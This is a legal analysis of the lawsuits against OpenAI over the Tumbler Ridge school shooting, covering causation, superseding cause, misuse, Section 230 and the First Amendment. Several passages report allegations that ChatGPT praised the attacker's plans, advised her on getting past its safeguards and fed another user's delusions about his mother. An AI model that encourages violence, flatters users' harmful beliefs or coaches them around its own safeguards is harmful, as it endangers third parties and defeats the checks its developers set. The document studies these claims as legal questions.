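GPT-4o therefore probably wrote most of the answers on the first account. It is less clear which model answered on the second, because nobody has published when she opened it. Someone who tells a chatbot about a ban probably does so soon afterwards, so GPT-4o may have written the reported advice on getting past safeguards, but this is only a guess from the order of events.

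Her last exchanges were almost certainly with a later model, unless she was a paying user who had selected GPT-4o. OpenAI said in January 2026 that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It withdrew the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, three days after the attack, as it had announced in January.

If GPT-5 or a successor wrote the most damaging answers, the plaintiffs could ask to amend their complaints to name it. Many of their criticisms of the Model Spec would still apply. However, they would lose much of their evidence about sycophancy, which concerns GPT-4o, and their best example of a feasible safer design would be the product that failed. This would also be awkward for OpenAI, which had presented GPT-5 as safer. The allegation about returning users would be unaffected, because it doesn't depend on which model wrote the answers.

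### Whether the attack would have happened anyway

California juries decide factual cause by asking whether the defendant's conduct or the product's defect was a substantial factor in the harm. The California Supreme Court adopted this wording for negligence cases in *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991) because the older term "proximate cause" confused jurors. A substantial factor is one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial, but it does not have to be the only cause.

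The standard jury instruction usually adds that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it. The design claims therefore require comparing what happened with what would have happened if Van Rootselaar had used a safer ChatGPT. Proof that, without chatbots, she would not have attacked the school would be insufficient, because the families are suing over a defect in ChatGPT, not its existence.

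Suppose the jurors believe that a safer ChatGPT would have reduced the likelihood of the attack from 100 to 70 per cent. The families would normally lose, because the attack would probably still have happened. In *Dumas v. Cooney* (1991), a case about a late cancer diagnosis, a California appeals court refused to compensate a patient for losing a less-than-even chance of a better outcome.

The families might ask for the looser approach of *Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois* (1997), in which the California Supreme Court let asbestos victims prove causation by showing that a company's product had substantially contributed to their risk of cancer. But the court was addressing a problem particular to asbestos, since no doctor can trace a tumour to one manufacturer's fibres. A judge may see little resemblance between that problem and the question of what caused someone to decide to commit murder.

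Whether a safer chatbot would have stopped the attacker depends partly on what ChatGPT gave her. If it gave her mainly information, OpenAI has a strong answer, because much information about firearms is easy to find elsewhere. Most of the rival chatbots that the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN tested might also have helped her, so a refusal by ChatGPT might have delayed her by only an hour.

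Van Rootselaar would have had more trouble finding encouragement elsewhere. A search engine does not praise its user's plans or remember her grievances, and a friend might have been alarmed. If the logs show that she was hesitating and ChatGPT reassured her, the families could plausibly argue that the design made a difference. If she had already made up her mind before the conversations, the reassurance might have changed nothing.

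Experiments suggest that chatbots can influence what people believe. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, an earlier OpenAI model, which argued against it. Participants' belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. This gives the families some support for arguing that a chatbot which challenged Van Rootselaar might have influenced her. But discussing a conspiracy theory for a few minutes is very different from planning a massacre, and no experiment could ethically test a chatbot's influence on someone planning one.

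Her return to ChatGPT after the ban is evidence for both sides. It suggests that ChatGPT gave her something she valued and did not expect to find as easily elsewhere. It also suggests that she was persistent, and a person who opens a new account after a ban may not give up after a refusal.

Neither side can question the shooter, so forensic psychologists would have to reconstruct her state of mind from the logs, her other writings and the people who knew her. The most persuasive evidence would probably be dated records showing that an idea appeared in ChatGPT's answers before it appeared in her own messages or conduct. If her plans came first and ChatGPT's answers merely accommodated them, the families would have to rely on the weaker argument that a refusal would have made her stop.

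Each plaintiff also has to show that the defect caused her own injury. If ChatGPT's help made the attack deadlier without making it more likely, some people at the school would have a good claim in principle, but it could be almost impossible to work out which of them would otherwise have escaped harm. Help that concerned only the school would not explain the deaths of Van Rootselaar's mother and half-brother at home.

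The reporting claim rests on a simpler causal argument, that the police would have intervened if OpenAI had called them. A 2021 US Secret Service study of 67 foiled plots against schools found that the plotters were usually stopped because somebody, often a classmate, noticed their behaviour and told an adult or the police. But a report helps only if the authorities act on it, and in Tumbler Ridge the police already had some reason to worry.

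### Police visits, guns and mental health

After the attack, the RCMP said officers had visited the family home several times over Van Rootselaar's mental health. Officers had also removed guns from the home and later returned them to their owner.

OpenAI could use this history to argue to a jury that better policing, treatment or gun control would have prevented the attack regardless of what ChatGPT wrote. Weichel reported that the company's September motions cited all three subjects as reasons to hear the cases in British Columbia.

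The guns have the most direct connection to the attack. According to a *New York Times* article reproduced by the plaintiffs' law firm, Edelson, the attacker took two guns from her home. If either was among the guns the police had held and returned, its return was a factual cause of whatever she did with it. Otherwise, the return explains much less.

In February, 404 Media reported that Van Rootselaar had used Roblox, an online gaming platform, to make a game that simulated a mall shooting. The game resembles the scenario that reportedly led OpenAI to close her first ChatGPT account, and it shows that her interest in mass shootings evidently wasn't confined to her conversations with the chatbot. OpenAI's case would be stronger if she made the game before she began discussing violence with ChatGPT.

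OpenAI could still be liable. When several failures combine to injure someone, each can be a substantial factor, and a manufacturer can't escape liability by showing that the police were also careless. For example, if a driver speeds through a broken traffic light and crashes, the driver and the city that failed to repair the light may both have caused the crash.

The attacker's mental health could help either side. OpenAI can argue that a long-standing illness, for which she had already seen professionals, explains the attack better than a chatbot does. The families can reply that her condition made her the kind of user an agreeable chatbot could influence most. OpenAI's published rules had covered conversations about mental health since at least 2024, so the company knew that people were having them with ChatGPT.

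British Columbia's own suit complicates the argument further because the province is responsible for much of the health care and schooling that OpenAI wants a court to examine. Its role as a plaintiff gives OpenAI an obvious reason to challenge how those services performed.

### Murder as a superseding cause

If the jury finds that ChatGPT's design was a substantial factor in causing the attack, OpenAI can still argue that Van Rootselaar's decision to kill broke the causal link between the design and the attack. Under California's standard jury instruction on criminal acts, OpenAI would have to prove that it did not know, and could not reasonably have foreseen, that someone would be likely to take advantage of the situation it had created to commit this type of crime.

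The defence fails when the defendant's conduct is wrongful because of the danger of such a crime. A landlord who leaves a building's front door without a lock can't put all the blame on a burglar, since locks are partly meant to keep burglars out. The families can make the same argument about ChatGPT's refusals. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse help with violence because some users are violent, so a violent user is the risk this safeguard is meant to control.

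In strict liability, the court may define the foreseeable event broadly. *Collins v. Navistar* (2013) concerned a teenager who threw a piece of concrete from an overpass through a truck's windscreen, badly injuring the driver. A California appeals court held that the manufacturer's responsibility depended on whether it could foresee objects striking the windscreen, rather than this particular crime. The case is of limited help to the families because objects can also strike a windscreen by accident, whereas a school shooting is always deliberate.

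OpenAI has better support in *James v. Meow Media*, the case about the Kentucky school shooting. The Sixth Circuit thought it was "too far a leap" from shooting characters on a screen to shooting people in a classroom, because millions of people shot characters on a screen and hardly any of them shot people. It also treated the gunman's decision to shoot as a superseding cause. OpenAI can point out that very few of the people who discuss violence with ChatGPT go on to kill anyone.

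But the makers of those games knew nothing about the boy who played them. OpenAI's system had flagged Van Rootselaar, and its staff had read her account. According to Mother Jones (2026), the company called the police only over a "credible and imminent" risk. That threshold is higher than the legal one of reasonable foreseeability, because a crime can be reasonably foreseeable without being imminent.

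The second account weakens this reply. OpenAI says it found that account only after the shooting. If so, the company could not have known what she was writing in the last months before the attack. The families would answer that OpenAI expected banned users to return, since it had a system for finding them.

### The iPhone on the highway

*Modisette v. Apple* (2018) may be the most damaging California precedent for the design claims. On Christmas Eve 2014, a driver on a Texas highway was using FaceTime, Apple's video-calling app, on his iPhone when he hit a car at 65 miles an hour. The car had slowed or stopped because of police activity ahead. Five-year-old Moriah Modisette died, and her parents and sister were injured.

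The family sued Apple in California, arguing that the iPhone's design was defective because it did not lock drivers out of certain functions. Apple had applied for a patent on technology that could do this in 2008 but had not built it into the iPhone. A California appeals court dismissed the case without a trial. It held that Apple owed the family no duty of care, and that the iPhone's design was too weakly linked to the crash to be a legal cause. The second holding also defeated the strict liability claim.

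The court didn't deny that distracted driving was foreseeable, and Apple's own patent application discussed it. But foreseeability was not enough, because the driver had chosen to use the phone at high speed and Apple had done nothing to induce him to drive recklessly.

OpenAI can make almost the same argument. It sold a general-purpose tool, the user chose to do something dangerous and illegal, and the plaintiffs complain that the tool lacked a safeguard the company could have installed. Van Rootselaar's choice was also far worse than that of the driver, who did not mean to hurt anyone. *Modisette* comes from an intermediate court, but a federal judge applying California law would normally follow it unless there was good reason to think the state's Supreme Court would disagree.

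The families need to show that ChatGPT did more than fail to stop Van Rootselaar. The Guardian (2026) reported that the September suits allege ChatGPT induced the attack. Apple had not induced the driver's conduct in *Modisette*, where he was using FaceTime to talk to another person. Van Rootselaar was talking to ChatGPT itself. If it praised her plans or helped her get past its safeguards, as Mother Jones reported, the families' case is much less like *Modisette*.

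*Modisette* also adds to the families' difficulty over what counts as a product. A missing account check is among the easiest faults to treat as a product defect, but it closely resembles Apple's missing lock-out. The sycophancy claim may serve them better on causation, because they can argue that OpenAI trained the encouragement into the model.

### What earlier attacks could have taught OpenAI

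Paragraph 31 of *M.G. v. Altman* lists earlier attacks to show that OpenAI could have foreseen this one. Gebala's complaint makes the same argument, alleging that the company handled her attacker's account with "full knowledge that ChatGPT had already been used to plan violence", according to Mother Jones.

Several attacks before June 2025 fit that description:

- On 1 January 2025 a soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a hotel in Las Vegas. Police announced within a week that he had used ChatGPT while preparing. OpenAI said that the chatbot had given him publicly available information and warned him against harmful or illegal acts.
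- On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. OpenAI has acknowledged that it identified an account associated with him shortly afterwards and gave information to law enforcement.
- On 20 May 2025 a 16-year-old stabbed three girls at a school in Pirkkala, Finland. He had reportedly used ChatGPT in his preparations.

The Florida case is the most useful to the families because it involved a shooting at a place of education, and OpenAI had linked an account to the gunman about two months before it reviewed Van Rootselaar's account. The Las Vegas case shows that the company knew by early January that an attacker might consult ChatGPT. The Finnish attack counts as notice only from the date OpenAI learned of ChatGPT's role in it.

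These attacks are good evidence that OpenAI could foresee violent people using ChatGPT, but weaker evidence that it could foresee ChatGPT making someone more violent, because an attacker may look up information in a chatbot only because it is convenient.

They also came too late to show what OpenAI should have known when it released GPT-4o in May 2024. For the negligence claim, they are mainly relevant to the decision to keep running the model without stronger safeguards. Strict liability depends less on what OpenAI knew about past attacks, but if the company argued that this crime was unforeseeable, it would still have to explain why those attacks didn't make it foreseeable.

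A company can be liable for an injury without having foreseen the exact victim or place. In *Bigbee v. Pacific Telephone* (1983), a man in a roadside telephone booth saw a car coming and could not get the door open in time. The California Supreme Court let him sue the companies responsible for the booth, even though an allegedly drunk driver had hit it, because a jury could find it foreseeable that a car would crash into a booth there. Under that approach, OpenAI need not have foreseen an attack on Tumbler Ridge Secondary School. It could be enough that a mass shooting by a user who had discussed mass shootings was foreseeable.

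### Misuse and the Raine defence

OpenAI has already used a misuse defence against the family of Adam Raine. In its November 2025 answer to their complaint, it attributed his death at least partly to his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. Its terms required users under 18 to have a parent's consent and banned using the chatbot for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had urged Adam more than a hundred times to seek help, and that he had been suicidal before he began using it. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that the company was blaming a boy for using ChatGPT in the way it was programmed to act.

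Van Rootselaar's misuse was more blatant. She came back after a ban, reportedly evaded the safeguards, and used ChatGPT to talk about killing people. But misuse is a complete defence only if it was unforeseeable, and OpenAI would have to prove that. The company had built software to detect this kind of use and had closed her account for it, which suggests that it could foresee the misuse.

The defence is even harder to make if, as reported, ChatGPT advised her on how to get past its safeguards. OpenAI would then be arguing that it could not have expected a user to follow its product's advice.

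Misuse is more likely to reduce the damages, since jurors can assign fault even to people who are not defendants. Under Proposition 51, a 1986 ballot measure, each defendant pays only in proportion to its share of the fault for non-economic losses, such as the loss of a child's companionship. Defendants remain jointly liable for economic losses, such as medical bills, so a plaintiff can collect the full amount of those losses from any of them.

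If a jury awarded a family $2 million for economic losses and $10 million for non-economic ones, and assigned OpenAI 10 per cent of the responsibility, OpenAI would owe the whole $2 million but only $1 million of the rest. In *Weidenfeller v. Star & Garter* (1991), where a man was attacked in a bar's car park, the jury assigned 75 per cent of the fault to the attacker and 20 per cent to the bar. A jury could assign Van Rootselaar more than 75 per cent.

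### When the AI itself gets the blame

OpenAI might also argue that the model, not an employee, wrote the answers Van Rootselaar received. California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, restricts that argument by barring defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

AB 316 expressly lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault, so it does not make AI developers automatically liable. These are the arguments OpenAI most needs. The company can still argue that Van Rootselaar caused the attack, or that it could not have foreseen a particular answer from ChatGPT. The second argument is close to the defence that AB 316 forbids, but not quite the same.

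The statute took effect about six weeks before the shooting but long after OpenAI released GPT-4o and closed the first account, so OpenAI could object to applying it to that earlier conduct. The objection would probably make little difference, because manufacturers have never had much success arguing that their defective machines acted alone.

### The Soelberg killing and the Florida State shooting

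The suits over Stein-Erik Soelberg also concern whether ChatGPT caused someone to kill another person, but they allege a more direct connection. ChatGPT allegedly supported his delusions, told him that his mother was spying on him and convinced him that she was trying to kill him, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. If so, ChatGPT helped give him a reason to kill her that he might not otherwise have had.

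No one has reported that ChatGPT gave Van Rootselaar a false belief about her family or the students. The families' case seems to be that the chatbot strengthened an interest in violence she already had. That is harder to prove because the jury has to decide how much weaker her intention would have been without the chatbot.

OpenAI can point to other causes in the Soelberg cases too. Soelberg had divorced in 2018 and had struggled with alcohol, and his estate's own complaint describes him as "more than ready to believe" what ChatGPT told him. The estate still alleges that the deaths would not have happened without his relationship with the chatbot.

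Judge Seeborg did not decide whether that was true when he refused to dismiss or pause the estate's federal suit on 13 April 2026. But he wrote that whether ChatGPT caused the mother's death "is not necessarily coextensive" with whether it caused her son's suicide. Similarly, even if the families in the suicide cases prove that GPT-4o led users to harm themselves, the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs will still have to prove that it led a user to harm others.

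The Florida State cases are closer on their facts, since they concern a mass shooting by a ChatGPT user. In September 2026 OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss a suit by a woman who alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. The company said it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

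That argument is less convincing for Van Rootselaar's first account, which OpenAI's staff had read eight months before the killings. It is more convincing for her second account if the company's systems never flagged that account.

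## Free speech and Section 230 as defences

Even if the families prove that GPT-4o was defective and that its design contributed to the attack, they could still lose on First Amendment grounds. OpenAI's November motion relies partly on this defence. Miller (2026) called the First Amendment a "looming hurdle" in *US suits against OpenAI over Canada mass shooting face First Amendment hurdle* on the day the families filed the April complaints.

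OpenAI may also have a defence under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which protects online services from liability for content that other people supply. Social media companies have used it to defeat many lawsuits, but it fits ChatGPT less well because ChatGPT writes its own answers.

### The free-speech argument

According to McIntyre, OpenAI wants conversations with AI to have the same protection as books and video games. That comparison defeats the families' claims only if three premises hold:

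1. ChatGPT's answers are speech.
2. Making OpenAI pay for harm that the answers caused burdens that speech.
3. The answers fall outside the few narrow categories of speech that the First Amendment leaves unprotected.

The second premise has support in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), even though the First Amendment restrains governments and the families are mostly private people. An Alabama jury had awarded an official $500,000 over factual errors in a newspaper advertisement. The Supreme Court held that a state uses its power when its courts enforce tort law, so the First Amendment limits what those courts can award.

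*How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* (Tone, 2026) applies this to chatbots. An AI company can't check every sentence in advance as a newspaper can, so a company that feared lawsuits would probably stop its models from discussing whole subjects. Tone works for a free-speech group, the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, and is writing as an advocate. But the worry is reasonable, because refusing too much annoys some customers, whereas one bad answer could cost the company millions of dollars.

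Still, the premise covers only liability for words. If a newspaper's delivery van runs someone over, the damages have nothing to do with speech. As in the argument over products, the families therefore have an incentive to describe defects that lie outside ChatGPT's words.

OpenAI's best authority for the first premise is *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), which concerned California's ban on selling violent video games to children. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the Supreme Court, held that games communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot, as books and films do, and that the player's participation did not change this. He refused to create a new exception for violent material, noting that children have long read gory stories, including Grimm's fairy tales. The state's psychological studies did not persuade him that violent games made children aggressive.

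The lawyers for Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, relied on the same tradition in *Garcia*. One of them wrote that "the medium makes no difference", as quoted by Courthouse News.

*Brown* differs from the Tumbler Ridge cases in two ways that help the families. California had banned a whole category of games without showing that any of them had hurt anyone, whereas the families must prove that a particular design contributed to particular injuries. Also, people wrote the games' dialogue, but nobody at OpenAI chose the sentences that Van Rootselaar read.

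### When words lose their protection

*Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) sets the test for incitement. Ohio had convicted a Ku Klux Klan leader of advocating violence after he talked at a rally about possible "revengeance" against the government. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction, holding that a state may punish such advocacy only if it is directed at producing "imminent lawless action" and is likely to produce it.

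Courts have applied this demanding test to lawsuits by injured people as well as to prosecutions. In *Olivia N. v. NBC* (1981), a nine-year-old girl sued over a television film after other young people sexually assaulted her on a San Francisco beach, allegedly copying a scene they had watched. A California appeals court ruled for NBC because the film had not incited anyone. In *James v. Meow Media*, the Kentucky school-shooting case, the Sixth Circuit decided the negligence claim under state law but added that the First Amendment was another reason not to expand liability. The parents argued that violent media had slowly worn down the gunman's moral resistance, but the judges thought this "glacial process of personality development" was nothing like imminent incitement.

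That reasoning is a serious problem for the sycophancy claim. If GPT-4o's agreeable replies strengthened Van Rootselaar's interest in violence over many months, they probably fail *Brandenburg*'s test for incitement for the same reason the games did. An answer on the day of the attack that urged her to carry it out could more plausibly meet that test. Her last exchanges with ChatGPT were reportedly that day and about school shootings, but the reports do not show that ChatGPT encouraged her in them.

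In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), the Fourth Circuit held that the First Amendment did not bar a suit against the publisher of *Hit Man*, because the book taught readers how to commit murder and did not merely argue in favour of it. A hired killer in Maryland had followed many of the book's directions when he murdered a woman, her disabled eight-year-old son and the boy's nurse in 1993. Their relatives sued the publisher for aiding and abetting the murders.

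*Rice* is the families' best-known authority, but its facts were unusual. To get an early ruling on the law, Paladin had conceded that it intended to help criminals. OpenAI will not concede that, and its published rules forbid ChatGPT to help with crime. The Fourth Circuit also warned that the First Amendment might protect a publisher who merely knew or could foresee that someone might misuse its information. The design claims rest on negligence and strict liability, which do not require intent, so *Rice* supports them less well than it supports the families' separate claim for aiding and abetting.

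Encouragement is probably the families' best evidence on causation, but it is the speech that *Brandenburg* protects most. Courts give less protection to instructions, which are weaker evidence that ChatGPT made a difference. In the Florida State University cases, OpenAI already argues that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information, according to Law360.

The families can also rely on cases about words aimed at particular listeners. In *Weirum*, the case about the radio station's contest for drivers, the California Supreme Court rejected the free-speech defence in a few lines, holding that the First Amendment does not excuse physical injury "merely because achieved by word, rather than act". A California appeals court later limited *Weirum* in *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), which concerned a young man who shot himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's records. The court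 noted that the station had urged listeners to act in real time, whereas Osbourne had recorded his songs years earlier.

On that distinction, ChatGPT is closer to the radio station, because it writes each answer immediately and for one person. *Commonwealth v. Carter* (2019) is an even closer comparison. Carter, then 17, pressed her boyfriend by text and phone to kill himself, and when he climbed out of a truck filling with carbon monoxide, she told him to get back in. The highest court in Massachusetts upheld her conviction for involuntary manslaughter and rejected her free-speech defence. But Carter knew what her boyfriend was doing, whereas no one at OpenAI was reading Van Rootselaar's conversations as they took place.

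Tone argues for comparing a chatbot to a stranger giving advice. It cites *Yania v. Bigan* (1959), in which a visitor drowned after a man taunted him into jumping into a flooded trench. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that the taunter owed him no duty, because a sane adult can ignore what he hears. The comparison fits Tumbler Ridge poorly, because the people killed there never heard the advice. Tone also accepts that courts distinguish a stranger who explains in general how people commit crimes from one who coaches a listener through a particular bank robbery. The unsealed conversations should show which of the two ChatGPT was more like.

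Van Rootselaar's age could also matter, because *Brown* left in place an older rule that lets states keep sexual material from minors even when adults may have it. OpenAI's free-speech protection may therefore be weaker for the alleged sexual answers that Judge Corley mentioned in her unsealing order. Those answers would support the design claims only if they contributed to the shooting.

### Whether a chatbot's output is speech

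No appeals court is known to have decided the first premise. The best-known ruling on it came in *Garcia*, the Florida suit over a teenager's suicide. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* describes Character Technologies' motion to dismiss as the first in any of the chatbot suits.

According to Mondaq's *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment?*, the defendants argued that they could assert their users' rights, and that users had a right to receive the chatbot's expressive speech. They did not claim that the chatbot had rights of its own. Character Technologies said the suit would "violate the rights of millions of C.AI users", as quoted in Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*.

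Judge Anne Conway agreed that Character Technologies could assert its users' rights. But FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* quotes her as being "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech. She thought the defendants had listed similarities between chatbots and protected media without explaining why "words strung together by an LLM" (a large language model) are speech.

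Conway declined to accept the First Amendment defence at the start of the case. She did not find that chatbot output can never be speech, and the case settled before she had to return to the question. The headline of Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) therefore makes the ruling sound more final than it was.

In June 2025, FIRE (2025), the group Tone works for, filed a brief urging Conway to allow an immediate appeal. It raised several objections to her reasoning:

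- Arranging words into intelligible messages is the clearest example of speech there is, whatever tool somebody uses.
- The rights belong to people. Developers make expressive choices when they train a model, and users shape its answers with their prompts.
- People have sued AI companies for defamation, which makes little sense if a chatbot's statements are not speech.
- If output has no protection, governments will have almost unlimited power over what a chatbot may tell its users.

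The last objection is the most persuasive. In a post republished as Libertarian Guide's *AI, Free Speech, and Duty*, the law professor Jane Bambauer repeats a colleague's example, in which Florida could ban ChatGPT from criticising its governor if chatbot output were not speech. Hardly anyone thinks the Constitution allows that. Barthold (2026) likewise argues in *AI and the First Amendment* that treating output as speech is better than letting the government decide what an AI may write.

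But this shows only that the First Amendment must restrain some regulation of chatbots, not that it protects every answer as much as a novel. A court could strike down a ban on chatbots criticising governors, because the ban targets an opinion, and still let a family sue over a chatbot's advice on carrying out an attack.

On the other side, TLPC, a technology law clinic at the University of Colorado, argued in its own *Garcia* brief that a model's output lacks human intent and expressive purpose because software produces it by statistical methods. The clinic compared this with copyright law, which does not protect works that no human created. Conway drew on a similar doubt from Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who wondered in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) whether a company still makes an expressive choice when it leaves an AI to decide which posts count as hateful.

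OpenAI would struggle to show that its staff meant to say what ChatGPT told Van Rootselaar, and it probably would not want to. It has more to gain from invoking users' right to receive information, which does not clearly depend on the sender's rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office delivered foreign communist propaganda only if the addressee asked for it. The Court relied on the recipients' rights and did not need to decide whether a foreign government had First Amendment rights.

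A right that belongs to users protects OpenAI only to the extent that users have an interest in what the chatbot writes. A novelist has a strong interest in a chatbot that will write a frightening scene, so the right counts heavily against a broad ban on violent subjects, but no user has a comparable interest in praise for a planned massacre. If Corley treats such praise separately, she could accept OpenAI's first premise and still let part of the case continue. She could also wait. TLPC argued that judges need facts to decide such questions, and the conversations in this case will soon be available.

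### Whether a duty to refuse is about content

The families can try to avoid the free-speech defence by arguing that they want a safety rule, not a restriction on ideas. The Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind Corley, considered a similar issue in *Anderson v. City of Hermosa Beach* (2010), a challenge to a ban on tattoo parlours. It held that the First Amendment protects the process of tattooing as well as the finished tattoo, which is why FIRE cites the case to defend the training of AI models. The court struck down the ban but accepted that a city may regulate tattooing to protect people's health.

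A rule requiring ChatGPT to refuse applies only to conversations about certain subjects, so a jury can't decide whether ChatGPT broke it without reading what ChatGPT wrote. In this it differs from a rule requiring tattooists to use clean needles, which applies whatever the tattoo depicts.

Judge Gonzalez Rogers rejected an attempt to get round this problem in 2022. A family had sued Netflix over *13 Reasons Why*, a drama about a teenager's suicide, and said they objected to the algorithm that recommended the series to vulnerable children, not to the series itself. She dismissed the case, writing in a line that Tone quotes, "Without the content, there would be no claim". Even in the later social media litigation, where she let some design claims proceed, she held that the First Amendment protected the timing of notifications about the companies' own content.

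The families' best chance is to base the duty on what the user reveals instead of on what ChatGPT expresses. For example, the rule could require a chatbot to stop replying once a user has seriously announced a plan to kill people. The user's words would then serve as evidence of a dangerous intention, and the Supreme Court held in *Wisconsin v. Mitchell* (1993) that courts may use speech as evidence of intent. The rule would also apply whether ChatGPT was about to encourage the user or object.

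The rule would also block good answers, such as a reply urging the user to call a crisis line, which many people would want. A court might therefore find that it suppresses more speech than it needs to. If the families added an exception for helpful replies, the rule would be regulating content again.

The plaintiffs could also argue that holding OpenAI to its own rule, which requires ChatGPT to refuse help with violence, would not impose the government's opinion on anyone. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), the Supreme Court let a source sue newspapers that had promised him anonymity and then named him, partly because the newspapers had chosen to make the promise. That precedent fits a design claim less well than a claim that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, because a product can be defective regardless of what its maker promised.

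A claim that ChatGPT should have refused is at least partly about content. That makes it harder to win but not hopeless, since *Rice*, *Weirum* and *Carter* were also about content. If the families define the duty more narrowly, it will threaten novelists and historians less, and the constitutional objection will be weaker.

OpenAI is also making free-speech arguments in the Florida State litigation. A widow there has told the court that the First Amendment cannot shield the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Her use of "conduct" suggests that she is drawing the same line between actions and words.

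### Section 230 and who wrote the answer

Section 230 is narrower than the First Amendment but more powerful where it applies, because a company can be immune even if the content is illegal. To use it in the Ninth Circuit, a defendant must show that it provides an interactive computer service, that the claim treats it as a publisher or speaker, and, most difficult for OpenAI, that somebody else provided the content.

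Under Section 230, a company loses protection for content if it is responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing it. ChatGPT composes new sentences, whereas a search engine shows users other people's pages. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* observes that the technology is called generative because it creates new content. During oral argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023, Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 would not protect an AI that generates its own content. His remark was not a ruling, but he might help decide the question if it reaches the Court.

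An AI company could argue that its model only remixes the human writing in its training data, but this seems weak, because a novelist also learns from other people's books and no one says those authors wrote her novel. A more serious argument is that the user also contributed to the output. In Reason magazine, the lawyer Jess Miers says it is hard to justify holding a company liable when it had reasonable safeguards and a user deliberately got round them. Eric Goldman, the law professor who rejects the idea that chatbots are defective products, has suggested that courts might treat the model and the user as "some kind of co-creators".

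Section 230 would help OpenAI with any violent passage that ChatGPT merely repeated from Van Rootselaar's messages. It would help less with text that ChatGPT added, because a co-creator is partly responsible for the content. If ChatGPT advised her on evading its safeguards, as *Mother Jones* reported, OpenAI would struggle to argue that the evasion was entirely her work.

Sam Altman apparently agreed on a podcast that Section 230 doesn't apply to generative AI, which is the families' position. Marcus's *Maybe Section 230 doesn’t shield AI companies from liability, after all* reproduces an exchange from a 2023 Senate hearing in which a senator reminded him of this. The families could quote it to embarrass him, but a judge would interpret the statute for herself and give a chief executive's opinion little weight.

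OpenAI's free speech defence can also conflict with its Section 230 defence, because the more it presents ChatGPT's answers as its own expression, the harder it is to argue that someone else provided them. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), which concerned a child who died after TikTok showed her a video of a dangerous challenge, the Third Circuit reasoned that Section 230 did not cover the company's recommendations because they were its own expressive activity. OpenAI can reduce the conflict by relying on its users' right to receive answers, which does not require it to claim authorship.

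### Snapchat's speed filter

Section 230 does not protect a company from every claim about its design, even where other people's content is involved. *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) arose from the deaths of three young men in Wisconsin, whose car left the road at about 113 miles an hour and hit a tree. Shortly before the crash, one of them opened a Snapchat filter that displayed his speed. Many users believed the app would reward them for passing 100 miles an hour. The families of two of the men sued Snap for negligent design.

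The Ninth Circuit let the suit go ahead. The parents accused Snap of breaking a manufacturer's duty to design a reasonably safe product. Snap could have met that duty by removing the filter, without checking or deleting anything its users posted. Snap had also built the filter itself, so the claim did not depend on other people's content. But the judges added that the parents could not have sued Snap for publishing pictures other users took of themselves speeding.

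The families can use both parts of this reasoning. OpenAI could have changed ChatGPT's memory, training or account checks without editing a user's posts, and it made all these features itself. However, *Lemmon* does not help them with the First Amendment, which the court did not consider. A speedometer on a screen also communicates much less than a conversation.

Framing a claim as a design defect does not by itself avoid Section 230 either. In *Doe v. Grindr* (2025), a man sued the dating app, which he had joined at 15, after four adults he met through it raped him. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 barred his design claims because they depended on Grindr's role in passing messages between users. ChatGPT carried no messages between Van Rootselaar and other people, so the case is of limited use to OpenAI.

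### The 2026 rulings

It is unclear whether OpenAI has raised Section 230 against the Tumbler Ridge families. NBC News reported that the company's November 2025 answer in *Raine* included the statute among its defences. But AI companies have not always relied on it. Character Technologies sought dismissal in *Garcia* on First Amendment grounds instead, and OpenAI won *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia defamation case, on ordinary principles of fault, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The court held that, given ChatGPT's warnings, no reasonable reader would have taken its false statements as fact.

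Seeborg's April ruling in the Soelberg case, which Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al* summarises, settled neither defence.

The closest rulings on Section 230 concern Meta's advertising tools. In *Forrest v. Meta* (2024) and *Bouck v. Meta* (March 2026), plaintiffs in Corley's court sued over other people's advertisements, which Meta's software had allegedly helped enhance. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) explains that the court treated Meta's contribution as a question of fact, so the company could not use Section 230 to end the cases early. OpenAI should find it even harder to get an early dismissal under Section 230, because its software writes the whole answer, while Meta's may only have improved an advertisement.

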